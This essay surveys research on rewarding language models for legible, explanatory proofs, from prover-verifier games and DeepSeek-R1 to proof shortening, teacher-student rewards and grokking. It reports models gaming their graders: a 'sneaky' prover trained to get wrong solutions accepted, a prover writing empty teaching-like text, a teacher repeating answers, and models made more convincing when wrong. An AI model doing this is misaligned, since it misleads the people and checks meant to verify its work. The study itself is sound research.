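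The team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The solutions, some right and some wrong, came from the starting model, the model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training, and models trained by another method described below. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained for correctness, especially on questions it could not reliably solve. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

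The time limit probably accounts for some of this. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read than one that works through it once, even if each pass is clear, and a reader with ten minutes might have done better. The experiment measures how well people can check a text in a hurry, which is a narrow kind of legibility.

### The prover-verifier game

The other method puts a reader into the training itself. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Each round of the game goes as follows:

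1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions until it tends to score right ones higher. In the first round, these all come from the starting prover.
2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems, with a prompt that tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that get a high score from the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for wrong solutions that get a high score.
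3. The researchers stop the round when the sneaky wrong solutions score as high as the helpful right ones.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state, and begin again.

The reward compares each solution with the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Suppose the verifier gives these an average score of 1. A helpful solution that scores 3 is 2 above the average, so it gets a reward of 2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. Any solution below the average gets −1, even if its answer is right. A correctness reward would give that right answer full credit, but the game penalizes it because the verifier could not tell that it was right. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed for above-average solutions.

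The game is designed to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. Real networks can only approximate this.

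The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored well. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which by the end were as legible as the starting model's. But according to OpenAI, the method improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable. One solution from that run, to a question about a man's age, opens by repeatedly promising to define useful concepts and introduce helpful notation, then answers 385 dollars. The team could not rule out that better settings would have helped. Still, the sample is a warning to anyone who wants to reward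 explanation, because a prover rewarded by a weak verifier produced text that sounded like teaching but had no content.

Pilot studies by the same team support the same conclusion. When the prover earned reward simply for high verifier scores, human accuracy did not improve significantly from round to round, and the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder for people to catch as the game went on. But only ten contractors took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

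In one successful case, the game made a solution easier for a hurried reader to check. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model found the father's age in two short lines, 9 and then 45. After five rounds, the helpful prover stated each person's age in turn, repeated the relevant fact from the problem before using it, and announced each multiplication. The new solution doesn't explain any more about why the answer is 45, and there is hardly anything more to explain. Grade-school problems suit experiments on legibility because their solutions are so standard, but that also leaves almost no room for one correct solution to explain more than another.

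Kirchner and colleagues also suggested leaving the prover's working alone and training a second model to make it readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* does this by training a solver for correctness and a "translator" to put its finished solutions into checkable form. This could remove much of the legibility tax. But a translator that keeps to the solver's argument can explain only as much as that argument does, so a laborious case-by-case proof will become easier to read without giving any more insight into why the result is true.

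### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied correctness rewards to a far larger model. It started with a model that had learned only to predict text and did not first show it examples of worked reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. A response earned reward for a right answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but not for the content of that reasoning.

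The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of words and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The chains of thought also became hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through.

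DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the many languages in the model's original training text. Little in the later training would have discouraged it. The penalty for drifting from a reference model had a weight β of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore kept the model close to a recent version rather than to the earlier model that had learned from human writing.

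DeepSeek first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward but stayed level with it. The reward left results in mathematics about the same and made results in coding slightly worse.

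Rewarding the use of one language therefore barely reduced performance in mathematics, in contrast to the loss that OpenAI's team had found. But counting words in one language is a much less demanding test than checking whether a weaker reader can verify the text, since an opaque calculation written entirely in English gets the full reward.

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. The chain of thought was therefore not rewarded for being helpful, and a reader should not take it as the model's best attempt to explain.

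### How illegible chains of thought are

In a 2025 paper, a researcher who writes under the name Jozdien reported that the released R1 and other reasoning models sometimes produce chains of thought that people cannot understand. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was. The average score was 4.3, and some of the text was gibberish.

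Much of this illegibility came from the company hosting the model. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jozdien's code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell to 2.28 and no response scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the original ones had scored 7 or more. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 per cent. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78 per cent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent in the new run. The first company was most likely running a damaged copy of the model, which wrote and reasoned worse.

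Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that the paper did not have good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien also passed on a complaint from others that the grader had given poor scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study mathematics with such a grader. There is still disagreement about whether illegible text can help a model reach an answer, even if clearer text would help it more. The comparison between hosts does not settle this.

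Correctness rewards can produce illegible text in other conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics while varying the penalty for drift, the length allowed and the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next word. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, led to high accuracy and reasoning with nonsensical fragments. This suggests that correctness rewards permit severe illegibility but don't always cause it, and that some settings bring it out.

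Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) defines it by whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning, since weaker models may have to monitor stronger ones or learn from them. A text could do well on that measure and still tire a human reader, who has less patience for long calculations.

### From a right answer to a valid proof

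A check on final answers accepts lucky guesses, and so does an examination that asks only for a number. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on such an examination. That score does not show how often it could have proved its answers.

A correctness reward also gives a model no reason to admit that it is stuck. "I don't know" gets no reward and neither does a confident wrong argument, but the argument might reach the right number by luck. Tu and colleagues studied this on factual questions, and found that DeepSeek's ordinary chat model left 480 unanswered while R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, 34.6 per cent against 27.5, but its accuracy on those that only it attempted was modest. Correctness rewards are not the only cause, since a smaller model trained to imitate R1's reasoning also nearly stopped leaving questions unanswered, and its accuracy fell.

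Automatic checkers make mistakes, some of which bear on explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38 per cent of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. Such programs can miss a correct answer because it has an unusual form or sits inside explanatory text. Language models used as judges make the opposite error. In work the paper cites, they accepted between 35 and 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. In practice, a correctness reward may therefore penalize a model for surrounding its answer with explanation, or reward it for sounding as if it is about to explain.

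Training on Lean proofs removes the reward for lucky numbers, but not the reward for opaque proofs.

### Whether the reasoning itself improves

Researchers disagree about whether rewarding correct answers makes the reasoning behind them more valid, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. The usual measure is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts ends in the right answer. By this measure, the reference model often catches up with the trained one when k is large. Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025 to count an attempt only if its chain of thought is also valid. Tu and colleagues report that the advantage of trained models often looks larger by this stricter measure, particularly where training had also rewarded the process. They also cite work by Yao and colleagues in which models repeated flawed steps, or wrote reasoning that did not match their answers, even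 as accuracy rose.

How much training appears to improve a model can depend on whether we count right answers or valid solutions. Suppose that on a certain kind of problem the reference model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 1 per cent of attempts and by valid reasoning in 0.1 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, it would get the right answer at least once on about 94 per cent of problems but find a valid solution on only about 23 per cent. A trained model that reasons validly in 10 per cent of its attempts would score almost 100 per cent on both measures, a gain of about 6 percentage points in right answers and 77 in valid solutions.

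Rewarding right answers should improve reasoning somewhat, because valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons validly in 20 per cent of its attempts, and that valid attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 10 per cent. Faulty attempts then account for 31 per cent of its right answers. If training with the drift penalty multiplies the weight of every right answer by 81, as in the earlier example, 67 per cent of all attempts become valid. But the ratio of valid to faulty attempts among right answers doesn't change, so 31 per cent of right answers still come from faulty reasoning. Training would therefore make the model's reasoning much better overall without making its right answers any more trustworthy.

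That calculation assumes the model can learn each lucky attempt separately. It may not be able to, because a faulty attempt that happens to succeed looks much like the many that fail. If training can only make faulty reasoning in general more or less likely, the result depends on the average reward for each way of reasoning, which is 0.9 for valid and 0.1 for faulty. With the same penalty, about 89 per cent of attempts become valid, and only about 1 per cent of right answers rest on faulty reasoning. A real model presumably falls between these two cases. When Uesato and colleagues added training on answers to a model that had learned to imitate people, the share of right answers with faulty steps went from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, a change well within the noise. That is consistent with a model that keeps its lucky attempts, though one small experiment from 2022 is weak evidence about the models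 of 2026.

Rewarding right answers discourages faulty reasoning, because faulty reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. It doesn't favour explanatory proofs in the same way, because an opaque proof of the same theorem also earns the reward. The reward can favour explanation only if the thinking behind explanatory proofs solves more of the training problems. A model could therefore learn to reason validly almost every time and still prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n², without mentioning that they can be arranged to form a square.

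## Training choices aimed at explanation

A developer who wants proofs that explain can change the training in several ways. The grader can read the whole proof instead of the last line, or a learner can replace the grader. The reward can favour short proofs, or people can choose which of two proofs they prefer. The developer can also leave the reward alone and have a second model rewrite the proofs afterwards. Researchers have tried versions of most of these, usually to get more valid proofs or better training data. So it matters what each one rewarded, and whether proofs that earn that reward also tend to explain.

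### Grading every step

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and rewarded it based on grades for those proofs. They said that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often declared faulty proofs valid. They therefore first trained a grader, which they call the verifier.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had an earlier model write solutions, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap scores 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives its own score s′. If it keeps to the required format, it earns

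1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a faulty proof the right score for an invented reason still earns the full amount. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's reports, and the team trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of the proof scores unchanged. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so part of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

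The model that writes proofs, the prover, must follow each proof with an assessment of it. With the format right, its reward is

0.76 s + 0.24 m(1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the prover calls perfect earns nothing, but a worthless proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A proof worth 0.5 earns at most 0.50 if the prover calls it perfect and 0.62 if the prover describes its flaws correctly. Unlike a plain correctness reward, this one therefore pays a model for admitting that it is stuck.

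For each competition problem, the resulting model kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked those proofs. A comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because the team used its own verifier to mark them.

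The three-level scale does not assess whether a proof explains why a theorem holds. The prover's instructions call for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", but the accompanying scoring rules cover only correctness and completeness. The induction for the sum of the first n odd numbers would score 1. The proof by layers would also score 1 if it counted the cells in each layer, but it could drop to 0.5 if it left the counting to a picture. The reward therefore gives the proof by layers no advantage, and it may slightly favour the induction, which has fewer places to leave something out.

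One rule could work against explanation more directly. A proof that cites a published theorem scores 1 only if it also proves that theorem. This is sensible in a contest, where a model could otherwise cite a theorem that already solves the problem. But in research mathematics, a good proof often explains a puzzling fact by showing that it is a special case of a known general theorem. Under this rule, such a proof would lose marks unless it also proved the general theorem, which would make it very long.

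### Rewarding parts of an argument

A single score for a whole proof does not show which part earned it. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards passages separately, but on logic problems rather than mathematical theorems. Given some facts and rules, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or impossible to settle from them. Before answering, it writes one section arguing for the statement, with a Lean proof of it; one arguing against the statement, with a Lean proof of its negation; and one arguing that the information is insufficient.

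The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and the right format. Each section then earns a local reward,

λ_p R_path + λ_v R_ver + λ_c R_cons,

which depends on whether the section reaches the right judgement, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the section agrees with its proof and with the final answer. The section on insufficient information has no proof, so the middle term does not apply to it. Training then uses each local reward to adjust only the words of the section that earned it.

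The results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, show how much care such experiments need:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Problems in plain language | 80.70 |
| Problems also stated in Lean, no reward training | 90.00 |
| The same, trained on random rewards | 91.94 |
| The same, trained on answers and format | 92.70 |
| The same, with local rewards added | 93.67 |
| Full system, which also repairs rejected proofs during the test | 96.53 |

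Stating the problems in Lean helped far more than any reward did. Training with random rewards, which carry no information, gained 1.94 points, compared with 2.70 from training on answers and format. The local rewards added 0.97 points, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Anyone who claims that a reward for explanation improved a model should also compare it with random rewards.

Accuracy also depended on which section received each reward. It fell to 72.75 per cent when Chen and colleagues swapped the local rewards for the sections for and against the statement. A developer could use the same technique to reward the sentences that give the reason for a theorem. This is still only an idea, because VeriLogic's tests counted only right answers and Lean cannot check whether a sentence gives a reason.

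Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, also divide proofs into parts. A model rewrites a prose proof as a set of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. Modules may not depend on one another in a circle. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules used in it are correct. In one attempted solution to an Olympiad problem, an early lemma established that a set cannot contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma relied on the much stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, as if the early lemma had established it. Checking the later module against its stated premises exposed the mistake.

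Barkallah and colleagues used existing models without further training. In research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors, their checking method found more mistakes than an ordinary reading by the same model. On contest proofs, both approaches found about 90 per cent of the faulty steps. The researchers suggest that reliable checking could supply rewards for training on hard mathematics, but they tested only the checking.

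A modular proof comes closer to explanation than a single score does, because it shows what each conclusion depends on. But it lists what one proof depends on, which may differ from what the theorem depends on. Proclus's complaint about Euclid applies, since a modular version of Euclid's proof about the angles of a triangle would list the exterior angle among its premises. The induction for odd numbers would be split into a starting case, a step and a conclusion, none of which would refer to a geometric square.

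### Rewarding shorter proofs

Models trained for correctness can write very long Lean proofs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention a machine proof of one Olympiad problem that is 4,357 lines long, with 16 times as many characters as the same proof in prose. They attribute the length to the reward, which covers only correctness and so leaves redundant steps in place. Their solution is a model that shortens Lean proofs.

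They measure length in tokens, the words and symbols into which Lean code divides, and leave out comments and line breaks. Training began with 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round the model proposed four shorter versions of every proof, Lean discarded the invalid ones, and the model learned to imitate the shortest survivor if it was at least 20 per cent shorter than the original. A second version of the model went on to reward training. For a proof x and a valid rewrite y that is no longer than x, the reward is the fraction saved,

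(|x| − |y|)/|x|,

and anything else earns 0. (The formula in *ProofOptimizer* has the two lengths the other way round, which would penalize every saving, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Repeated rewriting cut the average proof from 334 tokens to 75 on one collection of contest problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on a harder collection from the Putnam. The reward training used no penalty for drifting from the reference model, and its outputs became less varied, as the theory predicts. On the Putnam problems, the reward-trained version shortened proofs by 14.9 per cent in a single attempt, compared with 8.2 per cent for the version that only imitated. With the best of 32 attempts at each proof, the reward-trained version shortened them by 21.1 per cent and the imitation-only version by 26.3 per cent.

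Shortening sometimes makes a proof clearer. One Putnam problem defines a sequence by three starting values and a rule, and asks for a proof that its nth term is n! + 2ⁿ. The original Lean proof uses induction but restates its conclusion several times, taking 320 tokens. The shortened version checks the three starting values and applies the rule in 34 tokens, much as a person would.

In another example Gu and colleagues start from three equations:

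3a + b + c = −3
a + 3b + c = 9
a + b + 3c = 19

The task is to show that abc = −56. The original proof, at 214 tokens, subtracts equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, then finds a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. The shortened proof has 11 tokens. One built-in procedure establishes that a = −4 and another completes the proof, so the values of b and c never appear. Neither proof uses the symmetry of the equations. Adding all three equations gives 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5. Subtracting this from each equation leaves 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14. This argument is also short, and it works for any number of unknowns in the same pattern. Counting Lean tokens gives no reason to prefer it, because a call to a built-in procedure takes only a token or two, however much calculation it hides.

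In a third example, shortening removed the explanatory part of the proof. A sequence begins with 1 and 2, and each later term is four times the previous term minus the one before that, which gives 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362 and so on. Counting from term 0, the problem asks for a proof that 181 divides term 2015. The original proof shows that, when terms are compared by their remainders on division by 181, moving ten places along the sequence only changes the sign. Term 5 is 362 = 2 × 181, so 181 also divides terms 15, 25, 35 and eventually 2015. The same pattern can be used to answer other questions. For example, term 2010 must be one less than a multiple of 181, because term 0 is 1 and reaching term 2010 takes 201 changes of sign.

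The rewrite reduced this proof from 324 tokens to 82 and dropped the general pattern. The shorter proof shows only that 181 divides every tenth term starting from term 5, and it leaves the step from each of these terms to the next to a built-in arithmetic procedure. A reader can still trust the result but can no longer use the proof to work out the remainder of term 2010. The general statement was longer than the problem required, so a reward for brevity favored removing it.

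The researchers chose these few examples to display, so they do not show how often shortening helps or harms. Gu and colleagues measured length, checking time and usefulness as training data, none of which shows whether people understood the proofs better. They also noticed that some short proofs take much longer to check, usually because the rewrite replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force search through cases. Someone who wants to know why a result is true would usually prefer the efficient argument, even if it is longer.

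Shorter proofs are still useful to mathematicians who maintain libraries of formal proofs, because they are easier to store and repair. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main library of Metamath, another formal language, accepted 23 shorter proofs of known theorems from an early system called GPT-f. But economy in Kitcher's sense is a property of a whole body of knowledge, and shortening each proof separately can remove a general lemma that other proofs could have shared, as it did with the sequence.

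### Rewarding what a learner gains

Another kind of reward measures how much an explanation helps its reader. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a "teacher" model that is given both a problem and its solution and only has to write an explanation connecting them. A "student" model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward is based on the student's predictions.

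The reward is S − λD. S is the average log probability the student gives each word of the correct solution after reading the explanation. D measures how surprising the explanation is to the student. It is the average KL divergence between the teacher's predictions for each word of the explanation, made with the solution in view, and the student's predictions, made without it. The researchers set λ to 3. Both S and D also include a small term for the worst word, so that averaging over a long text does not hide one impossible leap.

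Suppose an explanation raises the probability of every word in the solution from 0.5 to 0.9. S then rises by log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If D is 0.2 higher than for a duller explanation, the penalty rises by 0.6 and cancels the gain. The teacher therefore has to lead the student to the answer through steps the student could almost have taken alone.

The teacher and student both had 7 billion parameters, and training used about 17,000 problems in mathematics and coding. To test the explanations, the team trained new students on them and gave those students other problems. It compared them with a student that Bespoke Labs had already trained on edited chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 for the same training problems. DeepSeek-R1 is almost a hundred times the teacher's size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a broader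 set of 500 competition problems (MATH 500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Text the student learned from | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 |
| The teacher's explanations | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without D | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without the worst-word terms | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 |

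In mathematics the teacher leads R1 by only one problem out of 30 on the AIME and four out of 500 on the larger set. It is still striking that such a small teacher matched a model of R1's size, though the teacher's task was easier because it already had the answers.

The fourth row matters most for explanation. Without D, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it. This made the solution very probable to the student, so S was high, but students who learned from this text did worse than students who had learned from none. A learner's confidence in an answer is therefore a poor measure of an explanation, because telling the learner the answer also raises that confidence.

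The complete reward predicted how useful an explanation would be. Before training the teacher on the reward, Cetin and colleagues had it write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by the reward. They then trained 16 students, one on the top-ranked explanation for each problem, one on the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between the explanations' rank and the student's later accuracy was above 0.89.

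This reward comes closer than the others to what philosophers ask of an explanatory proof, because the final measure is whether a reader can do something new. But the test covers all 17,000 explanations at once, so it does not show whether a student who has read one proof can extend that proof. Students may have picked up general habits, such as checking a result in a second way, that are unrelated to the structure behind any particular theorem. Cetin and colleagues cite an argument by Li and others that the form of a chain of thought may matter more to weaker models than its correctness. If that is right, much of what a student gains may not be mathematical understanding.

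The penalty on surprise may also work against some of the best explanations. A learner that expects a proof by induction will assign low probability to a proof about odd numbers that begins by drawing a square, even if every later step is obvious. One surprising sentence in a long explanation lowers the reward only slightly, because D is an average and the worst-word term has a weight of only 0.01. Still, the reward never favors an unexpected idea for being unexpected, though people often remember a proof for such an idea. The learner was also a small language model, and text that such a model finds probable may not seem natural to a mathematician.

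### Better examples and later rewriting

Developers can also train a model to imitate well-explained proofs before reward training begins. In theory the effect should last, because reward training with an ideal drift penalty preserves the ratio of explanatory to opaque proofs among correct ones. If imitation raised the explanatory share of correct proofs from 20 to 50 per cent, the share would still be 50 per cent after reward training. In practice the effect could fade, since developers may omit the penalty or keep updating the reference model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

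Experiments have shown that the style of the examples affects a model's later performance, which they have so far measured by right answers. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on shortened Lean proofs, it solved about 2 per cent more contest problems than one trained on the originals. Cetin and colleagues compared ways of preparing a small model for reward training. They first trained a copy of the model to get right answers and used the copy's chains of thought as examples. After reward training, the model prepared with these examples averaged 38.6 per cent on the three tests, slightly worse than a model that had seen no examples (40.8 per cent). The average rose to 43.9 per cent when GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the same chains of thought to improve their format and organization, and to 50.5 per cent when the examples were the specially trained teacher's explanations.

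Text from a model trained only on right answers was poor teaching material, and rewriting it fixed some of the problems. This result comes from one small model and one set of tests, but it bears directly on what a correctness reward leaves out. The rewriting improved the presentation, but it is unknown whether it added any reasons.

A rewriting stage involves a trade-off between staying faithful to the original proof and finding one that explains more. Barkallah and colleagues have a model correct any discrepancies between their modular version and the original, because a rewrite that quietly repaired a mistake would defeat the purpose of checking. That requirement rules out turning the induction for odd numbers into the proof by layers. A rewriter allowed to change the argument could do so, but someone would then have to check the new proof from the beginning. ProofOptimizer avoids this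 difficulty because Lean checks every rewrite. A model could therefore search safely among formal proofs for one that explains more, if its developers had a measure of explanation to use instead of length. Gu and colleagues say their method works with any measure that a program can compute from the proof.

### Judges who mistake polish for explanation

No program computes explanatory value, so the measure would have to come from judges. With human preferences, people read pairs of texts and choose the better one. Developers then fit a score u to each text, usually so that the probability of choosing A over B is

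1/(1 + exp(u_B − u_A)),

and train a reward model to predict u for new texts. With a written rubric, developers list the qualities they want, and a person or a model scores each text against the list. A rubric at least makes clear what the judge should look for. It could ask, for example, whether a proof identifies what the theorem depends on. But a model can satisfy that by announcing a "key idea" that the proof then never uses.

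Both methods reward whatever persuades the judge. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluated them. The tasks were reading comprehension and programming, not proofs. The danger is probably greater for explanation, because a later check can reveal that a convincing answer is wrong, but a correct but opaque proof that merely sounds illuminating will pass the same check.

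A small calculation shows how a slight bias in the judges can grow. Suppose that before reward training 20 per cent of a model's correct proofs are explanatory, 10 per cent are opaque but polished, and 70 per cent are opaque and plain. Judges prefer explanatory proofs to plain ones 73 per cent of the time, so the formula puts their scores 1 apart. But they also choose polished opaque proofs over explanatory ones 55 per cent of the time, which is a difference of 0.2. The scores are then 1.2 for polished opaque proofs, 1 for explanatory ones and 0 for plain ones. Developers add λ times this score to the correctness reward and apply the usual drift penalty with weight β. Each kind of correct proof ends up multiplied by exp(λu/β), which gives these shares:

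| λ/β | Explanatory (%) | Opaque but polished (%) | Opaque and plain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| 5 | 42 | 57 | 1 |
| 10 | 21 | 79 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 96 | 0 |

A modest reward more than doubles the share of explanatory proofs. As the reward gets stronger, the share falls back to its starting level and then almost to zero. The judges' scores keep rising throughout, so developers who watched only those scores would miss the decline. The table assumes ideal training and fixed judges. In practice, developers can collect new judgements as the model changes, which would help if judges learned to tell polish from explanation.

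The same kind of failure has happened in actual training runs. The teacher that repeated solutions to its student was exploiting a judge, and OpenAI's prover probably did the same when trained against its weakest verifier. Models are also less reliable as judges than their problem-solving suggests. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, was only 50 per cent accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. Jiang and colleagues warn that a learned model's criticism of a proof does not have the same standing as a formal check.

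One partial defence, based on the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, is to make the judge give reasons and have another model check them. A judge of explanations might have to name the fact a theorem depends on and point to the line where the proof uses it. The second model could then confirm that the line exists and does what the judge claims. This would catch a "key idea" that the proof never uses, but a fact that the proof uses only in a trivial way would still pass.

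Mathematical experts helped shape the reward for DeepSeekMath-V2 by marking proofs for validity and completeness. But none of the rewards in these experiments came from mathematicians' judgements of how well a correct proof explains its theorem. To create such a reward, experts would have to compare several correct proofs of the same theorem, which is slow, and they may often disagree. Shao and colleagues reduced the need for experts by having models propose faults and other models confirm them, and in the last two rounds of training this replaced human marking altogether. Their method works because a fault is easier to confirm than to find. A proof that fails to explain its theorem may have no faulty line, so the method may not reduce the need for experts in judging explanation.

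## Structure inside the network and structure in the text

The clearest evidence that a model can use structure without stating it comes from networks far smaller than language models, because researchers can reverse-engineer these small networks almost completely.

### Addition on a circle

Addition mod 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Only the remainder after division by 113 counts, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do these sums. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and learned only from the right answers.

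The network first memorized the training pairs. It soon got all of them right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 1 moves a number k/113 of a turn, and adding 113 brings it back to where it started. Adding b to a therefore means turning by a further angle wb. The network stores these positions as sines and cosines and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

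cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

One circle with k = 1 would hardly separate neighbouring answers, because an answer off by one would still score 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and an answer off by one would get about −2.

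The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with that sum, the error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance level, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

Training on right answers alone did not produce this structure. Training also included weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and without such pressure the network never got past memorizing. A memorized table and a set of rotations are equally correct on the training pairs, so something other than correctness had to favour one of them, as it would with two correct proofs of one theorem. The extra pressure favoured structure in the addition network, but the pressures in a language model's training may not do the same for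 proofs. The network was also shown the right answer to each sum, whereas a correctness reward only marks attempts as right or wrong.

The network can only output one of 113 numbers, so it cannot describe a circle. Nanda and colleagues did all of the explaining, which required some knowledge of mathematics. They found the circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into regular waves.

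Researchers can miss the structure inside a network if they analyze it with the wrong mathematics. Networks also learn multiplication mod a prime number, but for some time their methods looked much messier than those for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers analyzed the networks. Multiplying nonzero numbers mod a prime amounts to adding exponents. Mod 7, for instance, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis sorts the numbers by exponent, it shows that the network is again adding on circles.

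### One task, several algorithms

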